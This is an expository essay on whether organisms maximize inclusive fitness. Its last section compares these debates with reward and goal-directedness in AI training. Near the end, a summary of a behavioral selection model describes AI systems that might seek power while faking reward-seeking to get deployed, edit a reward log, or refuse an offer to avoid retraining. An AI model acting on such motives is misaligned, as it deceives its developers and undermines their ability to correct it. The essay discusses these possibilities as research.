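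In other runs, the main gene still specified helping or not helping, but modifier genes elsewhere in the genome could reverse its effect. If there were m modifiers for each behavior, a single active one had a 1/m probability of reversing it. With more modifiers, each one was less likely to act in two siblings at once, and the population came closer to 0.4, reaching it with about five modifiers for each behavior.

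Fromhage and Jennions then let the main gene's sensitivity to its modifiers evolve. With one modifier per behavior, selection reduced this sensitivity. This made the modifier less likely to act in both siblings, and the population reached 0.4. With ten modifiers per behavior, each one already had a weak effect, and selection kept the main gene fully sensitive to them.

The simulations show that several genetic systems can move a population away from the equilibrium at which alleles are in balance and toward the one at which individuals maximize inclusive fitness. They do not show how often this happens in nature. The program introduced mutations with intermediate effects at a steady rate, while suitable mutations might take a long time to arise in a real population. It also fixed relatedness at one half and limited siblings to two possible acts. Fromhage and Jennions argue that permanent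 genetic constraints are biologically implausible, so even rare mutations should eventually be enough to cause the shift. They acknowledge that they discuss genes that spread through the mirror effect while lowering inclusive fitness because such genes appear in theoretical models, not because biologists have found any.

Levin and Grafen suspect that all-or-nothing behavior is most likely in bacteria, where a single gene more often controls a trait. If a bacterium's genes can only switch a behavior fully on or off, Grafen's payoff may describe the outcome better than inclusive fitness does. In animals whose behavior depends on many genes and changes with circumstances, the all-or-nothing assumption behind the 0.2 equilibrium is harder to defend.

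### What correlation adds

Even with flexible genes, the mirror effect can determine which of two stable states a population reaches. Suppose b = 1, c = 1 and r = 0.5, and each partner gets a bonus of d = 1.5 if both help. In a population of non-helpers, an individual that started helping alone would lose 1 and give its partner 1, so its inclusive fitness would change by −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Non-helpers are therefore maximizing their inclusive fitness, given what others do. But an allele that always makes its carriers help would spread, because half of a rare carrier's siblings would also help, giving carriers an average change of −1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1.5) = +0.25.

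Once everyone helps, each individual is again maximizing its inclusive fitness, since one that stopped helping would have 0.5 fewer offspring and its sibling would have 2.5 fewer. Individuals maximize inclusive fitness in both populations, but we can't tell from this that the first population can change into the second. Fromhage and Jennions accept this point. They claim that maximization is necessary, but not sufficient, for a population to be stable against every kind of mutation. The evidential calculation explains the change because it includes the other carriers' help.

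### Evidence from acts and evidence from genes

The evidential reading has a more serious difficulty when genes are flexible. In the sibling game with interference, suppose every individual helps with probability 0.4, independently of its sibling. An individual's act is then no evidence of what its sibling will do. Those that happen to help average 0 extra offspring, and those that happen not to help average 2. An agent that wanted as many offspring of its own as possible, and treated its act as evidence, would never help, even though selection maintains helping in this population.

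The defender can reply that the agent should choose a probability of helping instead of a single act. If the agent assumes that its sibling will adopt the same probability half the time, it will choose 0.4, the value that selection maintains. Neighbor-modulated fitness is then still a quantity that something maximizes. But the evidence about the sibling now comes from carrying a gene for a certain probability, not from what the individual does on a particular occasion.

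How much an organism's act reveals about its siblings' behavior also depends on the gene that caused it. Suppose a helper stops helping. If the cause is an allele that always prevents helping, half of its siblings will probably have stopped too. If the cause is a modifier that is active in only one carrier out of a hundred, its sibling will almost certainly behave as before. The act itself has the same effects in both cases. To choose correctly, an agent maximizing neighbor-modulated fitness would therefore have to know which of its genes was responsible. An agent maximizing inclusive fitness would need to know only how its act affected itself and its sibling, and how closely they were related.

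Lehmann and Rousset describe the kind of quantity needed to defend the view that organisms maximize neighbor-modulated fitness. Their recipient-centered measure is a weighted average of the fitness of all individuals that bear an allele, and the usual behavior maximizes it in any population that no mutant can invade. But the measure belongs to the allele's bearers as a group, so it is open to Grafen's objection that such a group does not make decisions. Their exact version of inclusive fitness also belongs to a group, all the bearers of an allele in a given class. They find that each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness only when selection is weak.

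## Does inclusive fitness belong to the individual organism?

Inclusive fitness adds up the effects an actor causes, so it fits the idea of an agent better than neighbor-modulated fitness does. But an agent also needs its own total, which its choices can raise or lower. A calculation can sort effects by actor and still produce a single figure for a whole set of actors, which no one organism can maximize. Sorting effects by actor may therefore be necessary, but not sufficient, to define a quantity that an individual organism can maximize.

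### Three perspectives on adaptation

Lehmann and Rousset examine this problem in a model of many equal-sized groups connected by random dispersal. Each group contains members of different classes, such as queens and workers. A mutant allele arises in a population whose other members all behave in the usual way for their class. The allele's invasion fitness is the factor by which its copies multiply each generation while it is still rare. If no feasible mutant has an invasion fitness above 1, the population is uninvadable. Lehmann and Rousset ask what the members of an uninvadable population appear to maximize.

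Their recipient-centered perspective averages the offspring numbers of the allele's carriers, weighted by reproductive value. This average shows whether the allele can invade, but not whose behavior is responsible. A sterile worker has no offspring whatever it does, yet selection shapes its behavior. In Lehmann and Rousset's social insect example, males have offspring, but selection does not act on the males' behavior.

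The actor-centered perspective gives each class its own inclusive fitness. In slightly simplified notation, the formula for class a is

inclusive fitness = v_a + Σ_u v_u (−c_u + Σ_s r_s b_us)

Here v_u is the reproductive value of a gene copy in class u. An actor that carries the mutant allele has c_u fewer offspring of class u, its neighbors of class s have b_us more, and r_s is its relatedness to those neighbors. A sterile worker can score well by this measure because the formula includes the offspring it helps others produce. The formula holds however strong selection is, because c_u and b_us are regression slopes. But the formula gives one value for all the workers that carry the allele. When we vary the mutant behavior in the formula, we vary it in every carrier of that class at once.

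In the rational-actor perspective, each individual chooses its own behavior while everyone else's stays fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium. "Rational" means only that the organism behaves as if it had chosen well, whether or not it can reason.

| Perspective | What the quantity measures | Whose quantity it is | When an uninvadable population maximizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient-centered | Average offspring of the allele's carriers | All carriers | At any strength of selection |
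| Actor-centered | Effects caused by carriers in one class | All carriers in that class | At any strength of selection |
| Rational-actor | Effects caused by one individual | That individual | Under weak selection |

### Conditions that no individual controls

The exact actor-centered quantity depends on how often carriers of the allele are in each class and how often their neighbors also carry it. Lehmann and Rousset call these frequencies contextual distributions. An allele can change them over several generations, but an individual cannot change them by its own behavior.

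Suppose an allele makes its carriers much less likely to leave the patch where they were born. After a few generations, carriers will live among more of their relatives than other individuals do. The effect can be large, as the earlier figures for two breeders per patch showed. An offspring's relatedness to its present neighbors depends on whether its ancestors stayed, and staying home itself does not increase it. Some alleles spread purely by changing their context. For example, an allele that affects recombination can become more common by ending up alongside advantageous genes, without helping any carrier survive or reproduce.

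Lehmann and Rousset show that one can write an exact inclusive fitness that each individual appears to maximize. However, the contextual distributions in the formula must then depend on the individual's own behavior, as if an animal could choose its ancestry. They reject this as a general account of individuals as agents.

Weak selection removes the difficulty. If the mutant behaves only slightly differently from everyone else, or if the behavior has small effects on fitness, the contextual distributions are approximately those of the usual population. Relatedness is then the ordinary pedigree value, and each individual can treat it as given. Lehmann and Rousset prove that, under weak selection, individuals in every class appear to maximize their own inclusive fitness once the population is uninvadable. A field biologist can assign this inclusive fitness to an animal without knowing its genotype.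 Lehmann and Rousset expect the result to extend to fluctuating group sizes and changing environments, although those cases require more kinds of context.

If animals already maximize their inclusive fitness, no change in behavior can increase it, so biologists should expect the inclusive fitness effect, rb − c, to be zero or negative for any new mutant. A 2014 review by Andrew Bourke found only a weak tendency for measured values to be positive. Lehmann and Rousset reply that values near zero could mean that populations are close to equilibrium, so they need not count against kin selection. They recommend measuring rb by itself to test whether kin selection is acting.

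### Two denials that it belongs to the individual

Allen and Nowak (2016), in *There is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual*, reject the individual's inclusive fitness for a different reason. They argue that biological interactions are typically nonlinear, so fitness effects are not additive, and the quantity Hamilton defined does not exist in most evolutionary processes. They count six recent publications, some by defenders of inclusive fitness, that agree that individuals generally have no inclusive fitness and that selection does not generally lead organisms to maximize it. Grafen himself had written in 2006 that nobody had settled how to define inclusive fitness without additivity.

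Allen and Nowak's objection is about how to credit effects, while Lehmann and Rousset's is about control. Lehmann and Rousset use regression to divide joint effects between costs and benefits, which gives them an exact formula without assuming additivity. But the regression slopes describe a population and need not measure what any individual causes. Birch describes an example from Allen, Nowak and Wilson's *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013), in which a "hanger-on" trait makes its bearers seek out individuals that are already very fit. Regression then gives a positive benefit b, although the hangers-on do nothing for their partners.

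Akçay and Van Cleve (2016), in *There is no fitness but fitness, and the lineage is its bearer*, keep the concept of inclusive fitness but apply it to a gene lineage, meaning a gene copy and the copies descended from it. They regard inclusive fitness as ordinary Darwinian fitness averaged over the social, environmental and demographic states that members of the lineage experience. In the first worked example, helpers averaged 4.8 offspring, although no single helper had 4.8. This average measures the success of the allele rather than of any one animal.

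This view avoids the problem of individual control, since a lineage passes through all the contexts that affect its growth. But a lineage is not an animal choosing among options, so adopting this view means giving up the agent analogy or applying it to something other than an organism. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* suggests a role for both individuals and lineages. Modelers first assign survival and reproduction to individuals, then use these to calculate the success of lineages. For example, a seed either germinates this year or stays dormant, and drought and crowding determine how well it does. The success of an allele that makes seeds germinate with a certain probability can be measured only across the lineage, over many years.

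### Creel's paradox

Fromhage and Jennions want to keep inclusive fitness as a property of the organism, but they think Hamilton's definition removes too much. They illustrate the problem with Creel's paradox, using a species that needs one breeder and one helper to reproduce successfully. One member of a pair can choose its role, and the other must take the remaining one. Together they produce two offspring, both of which belong to the breeder.

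The breeder would have no offspring without a helper, so its inclusive fitness is 0 once we strip away everything due to its social environment. The helper gets credit for both offspring, weighted by relatedness, so its inclusive fitness is 2r. An agent maximizing inclusive fitness would choose to help, even though it would pass on more of its genes by breeding.

Fromhage and Jennions replace Hamilton's definition with what they call the folk definition, because many textbooks already use it, although Grafen criticized it as a mistake in 1982. An organism's folk inclusive fitness is the number of its own offspring, including those it owes to others' help, plus its effects on its relatives' offspring numbers, weighted by relatedness. For two full siblings, the scores are

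| | Hamilton's definition, with all social effects removed | Folk definition |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder | 0 | 2 |
| Helper | 2r = 1 | 2r = 1 |

The folk definition correctly favors breeding. Fromhage and Jennions count all of an organism's own offspring because none would exist without that organism. Even when others supply the food, the organism has to put resources into its gonads to turn that food into young. Biologists can avoid the paradox by calculating only the inclusive fitness effect of a single trait. Queller did this by applying Hamilton's rule separately to a gene for each role. But Fromhage and Jennions object that this approach gives no total for the whole organism, because the effects to remove differ from trait to trait.

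### The reference gene

To explain why organisms should maximize this total, Fromhage and Jennions imagine that the organism carries a rare reference gene, which is inherited in the ordinary way and rarely or never has any effect. They measure how well an organism propagates its genes by counting the copies of this gene that exist because of that organism. In ordinary diploid species, each of its own offspring adds half a copy on average, and each extra offspring of a relative adds r/2 copies. In Creel's paradox, the breeder therefore accounts for 2 × ½ = 1 copy, and a helper that is its full sibling accounts for 2 × ½ × ½ = ½ copy. The number of copies is always proportional to folk inclusive fitness.

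The restrictions are meant to make the reference gene representative, so that a behavior that produces more copies of it also produces more copies of most other genes in the organism. Some genes are not representative. A gene that gets into more than half of its carrier's sperm can spread even if the carrier then makes fewer sperm. A gene on the Y chromosome would benefit if fathers killed their daughters to feed their sons. The rest of the genome loses in both cases, so selection favors changes to other genes that suppress the effect. In 1977, the biologist Egbert Leigh compared this process to a "parliament of genes." Fromhage and Jennions expect this process to remove most such effects in the long run, because mutations can disrupt a complex trait more easily than they can build one.

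Rare expression also avoids the mirror effect, so the gene changes one organism's behavior at a time. If some feasible behavior would increase an organism's folk inclusive fitness, a gene that occasionally produced that behavior would spread. A population can resist every such gene only if its members already maximize folk inclusive fitness. This argument works even when fitness effects are not additive, as in the simulations of siblings that interfere with each other's help.

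### Comparing options instead of organisms

Folk inclusive fitness does not subtract the help an organism receives, so it can lead to double counting. Fromhage and Jennions avoid the resulting errors by comparing an organism with itself under different behaviors, rather than with other organisms.

Take the first worked example with the benefit of help reduced to 1.5 offspring, so that selection opposes helping. The averages are

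| | Own offspring | Credit for partner's offspring | Folk inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 3.90 | 0.75 | 4.65 |
| The same helper if we stop it from helping | 4.90 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Non-helper | 4.15 | 0 | 4.15 |

If a helper stopped helping, it would still receive the same help and its score would rise by 0.25, so selection opposes helping. Comparing helpers with non-helpers would wrongly predict that helping will spread, because helpers score 0.5 higher.

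### Wild and West's reply

Wild and West argue that Creel's paradox comes from misreading Hamilton. Their version of stripping leaves in the population average, which includes the help a breeder usually receives. Suppose the members that can choose their role help with average probability z̄. Their average number of offspring is 2(1 − z̄). Helping gives the actor 2 fewer offspring and its partner 2 more, so the inclusive fitness effect is −2 + 2r. Unless the two are clones, this is negative and the actor should breed.

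Wild and West's formula and the folk definition give breeding the same advantage over helping, 2 − 2r, even when their totals differ. If choosers normally always breed, the formula gives a breeder 2 and a helper 2r, which are also the folk scores. If choosers normally always help, it gives a breeder 2 − 2r and a helper 0. Each total includes something the individual did not cause, either the population average or the help it receives, and only the difference between options depends on the individual's own behavior.

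The dispute has continued over other cases. Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues (2024), in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*, argue that selection tends to shape organisms according to the effects that individuals cause, so the concept of fitness should focus on those effects. Wild and West respond to two of their examples, including a variant of a thought experiment by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In this version, Haldane can save only one of his two drowning children, one of whom he had without help and the other with help from relatives. Under a rule that ignored offspring produced with help, he should save the first child. Wild and West answer that favoring either child gains one offspring and loses another, so inclusive fitness gives no reason to prefer one.

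The other example is a termite queen, who cannot reproduce without workers and would therefore have an inclusive fitness of zero if we removed their help. Wild and West consider what would happen if a queen and a single worker exchanged roles. If the pair produces f offspring, the queen would lose f − rf and the worker would gain the same amount. With r = ½, breeding is worth twice as much as helping. They conclude that inclusive fitness easily explains why selection favors becoming a queen.

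They also reject folk inclusive fitness as the quantity being maximized, because an organism does not control the help it receives and because alleles that increase the total do not always spread. In their view, comparing options only cancels an error that the folk definition introduced, and so leads back to the inclusive fitness effect.

Wild and West also deny that rare expression makes double counting negligible, because a gene can be rare in the population but common among neighbors. Whether they are right depends on which individuals we compare. Suppose a rare gene causes helping in 1 percent of its carriers, with the original cost of 1 and benefit of 3, and r = 0.5. Averaged over all carriers, the unstripped total rises by 0.02, four times the correct 0.005. Averaged over only the carriers in which the gene is active, it rises by 0.515, close to the correct 0.5. Wild and West's objection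 applies to all carriers, while Fromhage and Jennions have the active ones in mind.

Wild and West acknowledge that nobody has shown that the folk comparison always gives the inclusive fitness effect, and they count this against the folk definition. Fromhage and Jennions could answer that the two quantities should differ wherever Hamilton's version gives the wrong result. Wild and West deal with non-additive effects in other ways, such as dividing a joint effect equally between actor and recipient under weak selection. They add that a published application of the folk definition also relies on weak selection.

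### Additivity among rare deviations

Levin and Grafen (2021) keep Hamilton's quantity and try to show that it applies more widely. They distinguish phenotypic additivity, which concerns the payoffs of behaviors, from genetic additivity, which concerns the average effects of genes. Two animals may interfere badly with each other whenever both help, so the payoffs are not additive. But suppose a mutant departs from the usual behavior on 1 percent of occasions. If its partner carries the same mutation and acts independently, both depart on only 0.01 percent of occasions. The gene's effects are then almost additive, even though the payoffs are not.

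This is the reason for their assumption, already applied to the two-player game, that organisms can evolve to mix behaviors with any probability. They also change Hamilton's baseline. He measured costs and benefits against a situation without social behavior, which is hard to imagine for many animals, and they measure them against the usual behavior in the population. In a group of N, the inclusive fitness of an individual that does y where everyone else does x is then

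w(y among x) + (N − 1) r [w(x with one y in the group) − w(x among x)]

Here w is the number of offspring. Suppose that in a group of five, everyone normally has 4 offspring. One individual gives up 1 so that each of the other four can have 1 more, and their relatedness r is 0.3. Its inclusive fitness is 3 + 4 × 0.3 × (5 − 4) = 4.2. This exceeds 4, so selection favors the change.

They use this formula to revisit Lehmann, Alger and Weibull's 2015 model of patches linked by migration. They object, as they did to Okasha and Martens, that the earlier test used the wrong quantity, because it counted all of the groupmates' offspring. With their own formula and probabilistic mixing, the conditions for maximizing inclusive fitness match those for an uninvadable population. But the correction to the formula can't explain the match. In the group of five, the earlier quantity is 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 for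 the helper and 4 + 0.3 × 16 = 8.8 for everyone else. The difference is still 0.2, so the match comes from the mixing assumption, as it did in the two-player game.

Mixing also weakens Lehmann and Rousset's objection about control, because a mutant that nearly always behaves like everyone else hardly affects which relatives its descendants will live with. And mixing settles an ambiguity in non-additive cases, where the effect of an act depends on whether the recipient is a mutant too. Since two relatives rarely deviate at the same moment, the biologist can assume that the recipient shows the usual behavior.

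Levin and Grafen prove the result only for organisms with one copy of each gene. They conjecture that a population that cannot evolve the required mixture will usually end up with the closest available average behavior, but they describe this as intuition.

### Improvement without an optimum

In his weaker position, Birch interprets inclusive fitness in terms of small differences from the usual behavior and does not require organisms to maximize anything. Effects shared by the mutant and the usual type become part of the baseline. An individual then has a well-defined inclusive fitness whenever the effects of its small deviation are approximately additive.

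The calculation failed for the alarm callers when calling was all or nothing. Suppose instead that all the birds call with probability 0.30, except for a rare mutant that calls with probability 0.31. With the same costs and benefits as before, the mutant's extra calling reduces its own offspring by 0.016 and increases its partner's by 0.034. The inclusive fitness effect is −0.016 + 0.5 × 0.034 = 0.001. If the partner has the same mutation, the extra interference reduces each bird's offspring by only 0.0002. The mutant's exact advantage is therefore 0.0009, so selection still favors it.

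Critics can ask why we should expect selection to act on such small differences. Birch answers that, given Hamilton's gradualism, these are exactly the cases Hamilton wanted to explain. Gradualism remains a disputed assumption. Birch cites work by H. Allen Orr showing that the mutations that spread early in adaptation, when a population is far from its optimum, are typically much larger than Fisher expected. Those that spread later, as the population gets closer, are smaller.

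Levin and Grafen adopted Birch's compromise in 2019, accepting that inclusive fitness maximization has no fully general proof while defending inclusive fitness as a framework for studying social behavior. Birch separates two views that biologists often combine. The first is that complex adaptation is the main thing to explain, which is a choice about what to study. The second is that selection can be expected to bring organisms close to an optimum. This is a claim about nature, and it can be false, since genetic constraints, random changes in gene frequency or an unstable environment may prevent this. For example, if new predators keep changing the best probability of calling before the birds can reach it, no bird ever maximizes its inclusive fitness. Each small change in calling can still spread because of its effect on the caller's inclusive fitness.

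## What follows for describing an AI system as an agent with a goal?

In reinforcement learning, a training program lets an AI system act, scores the results with a number called a reward, and adjusts the system so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Natural selection also makes successful behavior more common, so people may describe a trained system as an agent pursuing reward, much as biologists describe an animal as an agent pursuing fitness.

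We can explain why a system has its policy by asking which behaviors were associated with high reward in training. We can find out what goal its behavior serves by asking what would happen if we changed that system's behavior and nothing else. Suppose the helpers and non-helpers of the first worked example are programs that earn rewards instead of offspring. In the training records, programs that help earn an average of 4.8 and those that don't earn 4.3. Yet if we stop one program from helping, its own reward rises by 1 and its partner's falls by 3. The training averages resemble the recipient's count, and the effects of the intervention resemble the actor's count. This comparison is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding of the AI research on agency.

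### Changing what actions do

AI researchers have also based definitions of agency on interventions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over many trials, the mouse will start going left.

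The experimenter can also find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

The intervention test in biology measures the consequences of changing an individual's behavior, whereas Kenton and colleagues change the consequences and observe whether the behavior adapts. Their test is therefore closer to Sober's question of whether there was selection for an effect, since it checks whether the behavior exists because of its consequences.

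Whether something is an agent depends on what we count as the system. A thermostat will keep switching on a heater that someone has converted into a cooler, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The policy generally cannot adapt once training ends, so they count the training process as the agent.

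An animal with a rigid instinct would also fail the test, while its population, which adapts through selection, might pass. This resembles the view that fitness belongs to a lineage. But a trained system can pass without further training if its fixed policy lets it use new information. For example, a language model may change its plan when a user says that a software tool now works differently.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

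Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how closely a system's behavior fits a particular goal. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

Their calculation starts with a set of model policies. Each achieves a certain level of success at the proposed goal and is otherwise as random as possible. The researcher picks the one that best predicts the system's actual choices, and then measures how much better it predicts them than random guessing does. The score is

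goal-directedness = average log probability under the best model − average log probability under random guessing

Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score is always zero for a goal that the system's decisions cannot affect.

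We can apply this measure to a population in which everyone helps, treating each partner's behavior as fixed. Helping always gives an individual more inclusive fitness and fewer offspring of its own. The measure gives 0.69 for both quantities, because a policy that reliably minimizes a quantity scores as high as one that reliably maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give +0.69 for inclusive fitness and −0.69 for the individual's own offspring number.

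The measure was tested in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach a goal square while wind pushes it toward a cliff. The score fell toward zero as more of the agent's moves became random. It also fell when the goal area was larger, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher considers. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little. The measure also covers only situations where researchers observe the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to predict behavior in those situations.

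*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes their definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also finds problems with attempts to locate goals inside a system, and recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents, an idea it takes partly from research on organisms. Even if this criticism is right, interventions can still show what a system's actions cause, but not that one description of those effects is the system's real goal.

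### Credit when several agents act

When several AI systems learn together, a program has to work out how much each one's actions contributed to the results. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest solution is to give every agent the same reward, based on the whole team's performance. Another is a difference reward, which compares the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had done something else:

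difference reward of agent i = team result − team result if agent i had taken a default action

The three sisters' table of effects shows how these rewards differ. Suppose A, B and C are robots whose default action is to do nothing. As before, A helps B, B helps C, and C helps nobody.

| Robot | Reward it receives individually | Shared team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +4 | +2 |
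| B | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| C | +3 | +4 | 0 |

The individual rewards are the row sums from the original table, and the difference rewards are its column sums without the relatedness weights. A difference reward is therefore like an inclusive fitness effect for an agent with a relatedness of 1 to the whole team.

The shared reward gives C as much as it gives A and B, but it does not give any robot a reason to stop helping. If A stopped, the team result would fall from 4 to 2, and A's shared reward would fall with it. The difference reward subtracts an amount that does not depend on what the agent did, so both rewards rank the agent's options in the same order. In practice, the difference reward is easier to learn from because it removes much of the variation that other agents cause.

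Joint effects cause the same double counting as in biology. If two robots must work together to move a crate worth 1 point, each gets a difference reward of 1, because the crate would not move without that robot. The rewards add up to 2, so they are not shares of the point, but each robot still learns correctly that it should help when the other does.

### Robots that evolved to share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, let simulated robots evolve under controlled costs, benefits and relatedness. Groups of eight small robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the credit for an item, worth c points, or share it, which gave the other seven b points to divide equally. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connection strengths in a simple neural network that controlled its wheels and its decision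 to share.

The experimenters controlled relatedness by filling groups with clones in different proportions. For example, seven copies of one robot and one of another gave an average relatedness of about 0.75. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each combination, they evolved 20 separate populations of 200 groups for 500 generations.

Robots evolved to share most of their food when r was greater than c/b and little of it when r was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of one half on average but varied widely among populations. The rule worked even though many mutations had large effects. In one set of tests, 40 percent of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. But the payoffs were additive by design, so the experiment did not test the rule with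 non-additive payoffs.

The score that determined a robot's chance of reproducing was its neighbor-modulated fitness, though Waibel and colleagues call it inclusive fitness. It added the items the robot kept to its share of the items that others gave away. If each of eight clones collects one item, worth 1 to a robot that keeps it (c) or 4 in total to the other seven if it is shared (b), then each robot scores 4 when all of them share and 1 when none does. A single robot that kept its item while the others shared would score 5.

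The program selected robots by their scores, yet the robots evolved to share food, which lowers a robot's own score if the other robots' behavior stays the same. An observer who assumed that each robot was trying to maximize its score would predict that it would keep its food. Inclusive fitness correctly predicts that it will share. This is a reason not to assume that the number used to select an AI system is also the goal that best describes its behavior.

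### Building relatedness into the reward

Instead of letting altruism evolve, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, put other agents' payoffs into each agent's reward. They gave every agent an artificial genotype, a string of numbers that affected only its reward. If h is the fraction of positions at which two agents' strings match, then

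inclusive reward = own payoff + h × partner's payoff

In one experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible string of six binary genes, learned how to treat each opponent. They could recognize opponents but not see their genes. Agents with the inclusive reward learned to cooperate with opponents for which h was greater than the cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b, but all agents learned to defect without that reward.

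A second experiment had eight communities of eight agents, and all agents in a community had the same genotype. Agents could not recognize their opponents, so each learned a single behavior for all of them. Cooperation was more common when agents received the inclusive reward, when benefits were larger relative to costs, and when fewer of an agent's connections led outside its community.

Rosseau and colleagues think these results match Hamilton's rule. In the first experiment, the match follows from the reward, because cooperating changes an agent's inclusive reward by hb − c. The experiment shows that the agents can learn to maximize this reward, but not that selection would favor the same behavior.

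Also, h is the fraction of positions at which two agents match, whereas relatedness in Hamilton's later, statistical sense is measured against the population average. With two equally common variants of each gene, unrelated agents match at half of their positions on average, so an opponent that matches at three of six has h = 0.5 but a relatedness of zero. If b is three times c, the inclusive reward favors helping this opponent, while selection on genes would oppose it.

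The reward includes the partner's whole payoff, as Hamilton's 1971 sum did, not just the part the agent caused. This does not change which action is best in these games, but it can make learning harder in more complex ones. Rosseau and colleagues plan to use a simulated world where agents move, gather food, fight and reproduce, and where an action may affect others much later or far away. They expect credit assignment to be a problem there.

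### Rewards that depend on a prediction

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of a box depend on a prediction of what the chooser will do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in situations of this kind, where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. The learners are value-based, meaning they estimate how much reward each action brings and choose accordingly.

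A policy is ratifiable if it uses only actions that are optimal given that the learner has that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases the learner normally cannot settle on it.

Suppose a learner takes only the closed box with probability p, and the predictor puts $1 million in it with the same probability. The average earnings are

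closed box alone: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at every value of p, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. That policy earns $1,000, while always taking only the closed box would earn $1 million. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which generalizes this kind of environment, describes taking only the closed box as the optimal strategy. The results differ because the test for ratifiability compares single actions while the policy, and so the prediction, stays fixed, whereas the test for optimality compares whole policies and lets the prediction change with them.

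The person or program that assigns the rewards may also favor one of these comparisons. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to maximize a score that an overseer assigns based on each action's expected value. The agent's choices can then depend on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected value, so we cannot infer from those choices alone how the agent evaluates its options.

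### What selection reveals about motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay by Mallen and Shlegeris, applies reasoning about selection directly to AI systems. Its basic units are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a system that affect its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that led to well-rewarded actions, so we should expect a system to contain patterns whose effects on behavior cause training to select them.

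Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that some very different motivations could do equally well in training. A system might want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. It might want something else in the long run, such as power, and seek reward so that its developers will deploy it. Or it might have several narrower motivations that together produce well-rewarded behavior, such as passing tests in one situation and pleasing the user in another.

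Correlates of reward are not all equally useful to pursue. Suppose a training program records each reward in a log file. A system that wants high numbers in the log will do well in training if it can only get them by completing its tasks. If it learns to edit the file, the numbers will rise, but training will not favor the system for editing it. A goal is therefore useful to pursue only if its correlation with selection holds when the system acts to achieve it. Similarly, individuals that help in the worked example tend to have helpful neighbors, but an individual can't get more help by helping.

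Interventions can also distinguish motivations that look the same in training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe tests in which developers credibly offer a system high reward for harmful or unproductive behavior. A system that wants reward would accept, while one that wants to keep its influence after deployment would refuse, because accepting might lead developers to retrain it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI gives a simpler example of an image classifier that seemed to diagnose disease from X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them. Testing it on X-rays of sick and healthy patients from the same hospital would reveal this.

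Selection also only partly explains a system's motives. Mallen and Shlegeris note that much of the behavior of current language models still comes from their initial training on text, and that many models never try some of the behaviors that reinforcement learning would reward. A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the selection model leaves out a system's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motives. It also says cultural processes will probably matter more as systems communicate and remember more.

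### One copy or all of them

Most reinforcement learning has no offspring to count, which limits the comparison with evolution. Gradient training, the usual method for neural networks, repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. There are no carriers of rival alleles and no population average, so relatedness has no obvious equivalent. Waibel and colleagues' robots are closer to biological evolution because the program that produced them copied, mutated and selected genomes.

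Copies of an AI model also make it unclear what it means to change one agent's behavior alone. Suppose two copies of a model play the helping game, and each independently helps with probability p. Each copy's expected reward is 4 − p + 3p = 4 + 2p. If we raise p for only one copy, its expected reward falls by 1 per unit of increase. If we raise p for both by changing the parameters they share, each copy's expected reward rises by 2 per unit. Taylor and Frank's expression, −1 + 3R, gives the first result when R = 0 and the second when R = 1.

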